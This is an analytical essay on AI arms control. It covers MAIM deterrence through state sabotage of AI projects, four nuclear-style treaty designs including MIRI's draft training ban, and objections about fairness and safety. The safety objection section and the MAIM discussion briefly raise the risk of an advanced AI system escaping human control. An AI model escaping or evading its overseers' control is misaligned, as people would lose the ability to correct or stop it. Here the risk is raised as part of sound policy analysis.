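Limits on chemical and biological weapons are harder to verify than limits on missiles. The chemical industry is enormous, but inspectors can test for particular banned substances, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets them visit commercial plants. A laboratory that studies a disease in order to make a vaccine can look much like one that studies it in order to spread it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because it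 feared they would put companies' secrets and its own defensive research at risk.

The two governments could avoid part of the problem by capping the size of the largest training runs. The cap would apply to every use, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was military. Training at this scale also takes place in far fewer buildings than AI use does. But a cap would hold back medicine and industry as well as weapons, so the two countries would give up much more than they would under a limit on missile silos. It could also do little about the military use of existing models.

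### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If agreements prove impossible, rivals might restrain each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They fear that one country could build AI far more capable than humans and use it to dominate the others, or lose control of it. A rival that saw this coming would have strong reasons to sabotage the project. If every country expects sabotage, none has much to gain by trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

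The threats escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying on the project, then try covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on power stations or data centres, and finally bomb them. To keep the system stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments make these steps clear to one another, build large data centres away from cities, and make the projects more transparent.

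MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the form of nuclear deterrence in which both sides have a second-strike capability. That capability lets a country safely wait until it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it must act before its rival succeeds, and its attack has to work. The RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticises the comparison along these lines. MAIM is more like Israel's attack on Osirak than nuclear deterrence, and that raid set off a larger, secret programme.

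Sabotage would probably only delay an AI project, since the developers would keep their knowledge and copies of the weights. Suppose a project can continue in any of five data centres, and a rival has an 80 per cent chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of disabling all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Supporters can answer that repeated interference by a rival might make a bid for dominance too slow and expensive to be worthwhile, even if it never destroys the project permanently. The largest data centres are also hard to hide or replace quickly. This answer is reasonable while progress depends on a few huge sites, but it weakens as the computing power needed for a given ability falls.

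The rival also has to notice the project in time. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that governments would have to judge progress from indirect signs such as chips and buildings, so they could miss a breakthrough in training methods or react to a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025), responding to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that spies can learn a great deal from companies with thousands of employees and weak security. They are probably right about present companies, but better security would then make the world less stable, and governments would have a reason to want their own secrets to leak.

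Nuclear deterrence has a clear line, since everybody can recognise a nuclear attack on a city. A bid for AI dominance would look like ordinary commercial research for most of its course. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at AI systems that improve AI with little human involvement. That would be more precise, but companies hand this work to AI gradually, so rivals could disagree for months about whether one of them had crossed the line.

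The most serious objection is that the attack could start a war, since a missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on an established nuclear power. This makes the threats at the upper end of the ladder hard to believe. The defence of MAIM is that most sabotage would be covert and limited, and that a country facing permanent domination might accept the risk of war. But a government that expected to be permanently dominated would be tempted to strike early, while its rival's project was small and easy to damage. MAIM could therefore undermine strategic stability by rewarding whoever strikes first.

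Threats of sabotage would also make both countries less willing to accept inspections. China would have reason to hide the power lines of its largest data centres, much as Iran has reason to hide its uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could act as inspectors and report only whether a project breaks the agreed limits. Each country would first have to be sure that the other had not tampered with these systems.

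## Proposals for an AI agreement modelled on nuclear treaties

Many plans for an international AI agreement draw on nuclear treaties. Some, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would keep newcomers out and leave the leading countries largely free, while others would also limit the leading countries.

Four proposals range from a short statement to a full draft treaty. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is the short statement, written by three of the company's founders about AI far more capable than humans. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe a design called NPT+ in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. O'Keefe (2024) models *Chips for Peace* on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which helped lead to the IAEA. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature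 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

### Four designs

| | OpenAI | Emery-Xu and colleagues | O'Keefe | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Leading companies, then governments | A few major powers, and the countries that agree to go without | The United States and its democratic allies, then most willing states | The United States and China, then as many states as possible |
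| Limits on newcomers | None below a threshold | No access to the technology or its main inputs | No advanced chips for non-members | The same limits as the leaders; no AI chips for non-members |
| Limits on incumbents | Inspections and safety standards, perhaps a cap on yearly progress | Norms for using AI, but no cap on developing it | Safety standards for frontier models | A ban on large training runs and some research |
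| Offered in return | Not specified | Compensation and remote access to models | Subsidised access, computing power, training or cash | Continued use of existing AI, security benefits |
| Checks | Audits, tests, tracking of compute and energy | Tracking of chips between countries | Inspections, peer reviews, national intelligence | Inspectors in data centres, chip tracking, interviews, intelligence |
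| Enforcement | Not specified | Rewards and pressure from the major powers | Expulsion and loss of chips | Sanctions, then disruption of the offending project |

OpenAI's founders wanted an international authority to inspect any project above a set level of capability or compute. It would start with the leading companies, whereas the IAEA mostly inspects countries without the bomb. Smaller companies and open-source projects below that level would not need licences or audits. The founders also suggested limiting how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, though no agreed unit exists for measuring this. They did not propose stopping development altogether, because they thought that would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. They did not explain what would happen to a company or government that refused inspection.

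NPT+ would leave the major powers free to develop AI. It combines controls that keep the technology within a small club, norms for how members use it, and compensation for everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it "the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent" for powerful military technology. They list arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful weapon that had no ready substitute. The major powers that banned biological weapons in 1972, for example, already had nuclear weapons.

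The INF Treaty and START I fit this claim, since both superpowers kept other missiles that could do much the same job. The 1922 treaty limiting battleships, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have, fits it less well. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, although navies went on building cruisers and submarines. The historical claim is therefore mostly right, but it shows that such limits are rare rather than impossible. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say it is too soon to choose between NPT+, verified limits on everyone, and an international monopoly of the kind Baruch proposed in 1946.

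O'Keefe would ask more of the leaders. Members of Chips for Peace would have to hold frontier models in their territory to common safety standards, which would address only catastrophic risks. They would write the standards into their own laws, and a central organisation would check that they had done so. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. This threat depends on controlling the supply of chips, and it will weaken if China learns to make and export comparable ones. In 2024, O'Keefe noted that the United States and its allies contributed over 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe also acknowledges that governments may be lenient with their own companies, or refuse to regulate AI projects that they run themselves.

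MIRI's draft agreement would stop the leading AI developers from advancing by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the level at which the American rule of January 2025 would have controlled a model's weights. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would have banned it. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only methods on an approved list. The two countries would govern the agreement through a council in which either could block a decision. The halt could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI.

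The draft also requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, an unmonitored group of 16 would reach the banned level in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

The same group could pass 10²² operations in 18 days, so a developer could secretly carry out a smaller run that legally needed approval. The limit is still very strict by present standards. The November 2026 US rule on rented computing power lets Chinese companies rent about 758 H100s without a licence, 47 times as many.

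Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures that make each country's AI work more visible to the other.

### Why limits on chips may not be enough

Like the American limits on chips, a cap on training compute would weaken as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations in five years' time would produce a model as capable as one that today takes

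10²⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a compute cap for all developers, which experts would lower whenever a model reached a known level of ability with less compute. But if the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling for long enough, inspectors would have to monitor computers in people's homes.

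MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up paper by the draft's lead author, examines how governments could check this. The main difficulty is that much AI research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft, of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, which is half the draft's limit for unmonitored chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

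Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea that works in a small experiment also works at full scale, so a secret group might have to use a large, monitored data centre, where inspectors could review its code for unfamiliar methods. Governments could also monitor the researchers themselves, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher lists 28 possible measures, from interviews and search warrants to automated reviews of companies' code, and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be best at finding secret projects. He guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

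Whistleblowers and interviews will be less useful if AI systems take over most of the research, because a secret data centre could then run many copies of an AI researcher with few people to report it. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because knowing how to build a bomb is no use without fissile material. A research ban also carries a political risk that uranium safeguards do not, since a government could use its new powers over researchers to suppress legitimate science or silence its critics.

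### The fairness objection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries renounced nuclear weapons and were promised civilian nuclear technology. A club that kept advanced AI for itself would require the excluded countries to give up more, because the same models are useful in business, medicine and government. O'Keefe expects the countries that first develop such AI to take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that NPT+ would divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". They think restricting chips could prove impossible if advanced AI needs only the chips that ordinary economies depend on.

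Supporters reply that outsiders could have most of the benefits without the technology itself. Under NPT+, people everywhere could use the models over the internet while the weights stayed on members' computers. O'Keefe would let each country choose from several kinds of help, including cash, subsidised access and models adapted to local needs. He wants recipient countries to take the lead in deciding what the help should be. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a formal guarantee to share the gains could persuade some weaker states to drop out of the race.

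Verdier's condition for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that rewards and avoided penalties must at least match what a state gives up, shows why the guarantee matters. Suppose a frontier model would be worth 10 to a country for military purposes and 40 for economic ones. Without any sharing, the club would have to make up the full 50. If remote access provided nine-tenths of the economic value, or 36, the club would have to make up only

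50 − 36 = 14

But if the country saw an even chance that the club would cut it off, it would value the access at 18, and the gap would grow to

50 − 18 = 32

Countries have some reason to doubt such promises. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries think international programmes for sharing technology, like the IAEA's, have fallen short of their aims. He also sees a danger that a country could accept chips or model weights and then leave the agreement with them, much as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the plutonium it had produced as a member. The club could protect itself by offering only access it can withdraw, but that would make other countries feel dependent. Offering cash and older, safer models would avoid both problems, though it would not close the gap with the leaders.

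MIRI's draft treats countries more equally, because the ban would also bind the United States and China. But those two countries would control the council, approve other countries' medium-sized training runs and deny AI chips to any country that stayed out. Companies could also keep running models they had trained before the ban, so the countries with the best models would keep some of their advantage. Scher and colleagues nonetheless list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan.

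### The safety objection

Keeping newcomers out does little good if the main danger is what the leading developers build. A country can keep a nuclear weapon for decades without using it, but some researchers fear that a sufficiently advanced AI system could escape human control, whichever country developed it. Scher and colleagues therefore regard a halt that covers everyone as the only acceptable solution. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that many of the worst risks arise during development, and that non-proliferation lowers them only by reducing the number of developers.

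Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing control of a dangerous system. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer does so within ten years is

Ten developers: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Two developers: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

Under these assumptions, non-proliferation would cut the risk by more than half and still leave a one-in-three chance of disaster.

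The remaining risk would be lower if developers had less reason to take chances as the technology matured. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this happened with nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, extra warheads were of little use, which made START possible. AI could follow the same course if developers learned to build one class of systems safely and gained little from building other kinds. If riskier systems still offered large advantages, leading developers would keep taking risks.

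Non-proliferation could also be a first step towards limits on the leading AI developers. If there were only a few developers, each could watch the others more closely and more easily tell who had broken a rule. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty supported START because the United States and Russia might have wanted more warheads if they had faced more nuclear states. China's nuclear build-up supports their point, since American officials gave it as a reason not to accept further limits with Russia alone.

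Non-proliferation would make an agreement among the few remaining competitors easier to negotiate and check, but it would not by itself make them want limits. In 1970 the two superpowers owned nearly all the world's warheads, and the total kept rising for another 16 years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In this model, spending on safety can even increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. If the only competitors were the United States and China, they could easily end up in a close race.

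### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many critics, including Klyman and Piliero, think the two technologies are too different for nuclear policies to apply to AI. Other works in the review point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the dangers of AI.

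Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers use it in three ways:

- Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing a rivalry precisely.
- Past failures, above all the Baruch Plan, suggest which proposals are likely to fail again.
- The early history makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body.

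This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is less helpful for choosing among the four designs. The review covers only works that examine a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so it probably leaves out many people who consider the comparison useless. Scher and colleagues, who cite a precedent for nearly every part of their draft, also say that precedents show that governments can adopt a measure, but not that it will work for AI.

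### Waiting for a shared sense of vulnerability

In a 2025 study that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and co-authors use nuclear history to explain why they think an AI agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain from restraint. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the earlier Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

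Nuti's explanation of the treaty is similar, and Coe and Vaynman agree that the superpowers had come to see other countries' weapons as a danger. The United States and China might accept something like NPT+ for a similar reason, if both feared what terrorists or weaker states could do with advanced AI. To accept MIRI's draft, each would also have to fear what its own developers were building. Trump's main worry about AI is that China will take the lead, which gives him a reason to support an agreement like NPT+ and resist one like MIRI's.

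A crisis could change governments' views quickly. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to take seriously plans that would normally have seemed naive. Scher and colleagues want a treaty text ready in case world leaders become similarly alarmed about AI. But alarm about the bomb did not save the Baruch Plan, because the Soviet Union was more afraid of being left without a bomb of its own.
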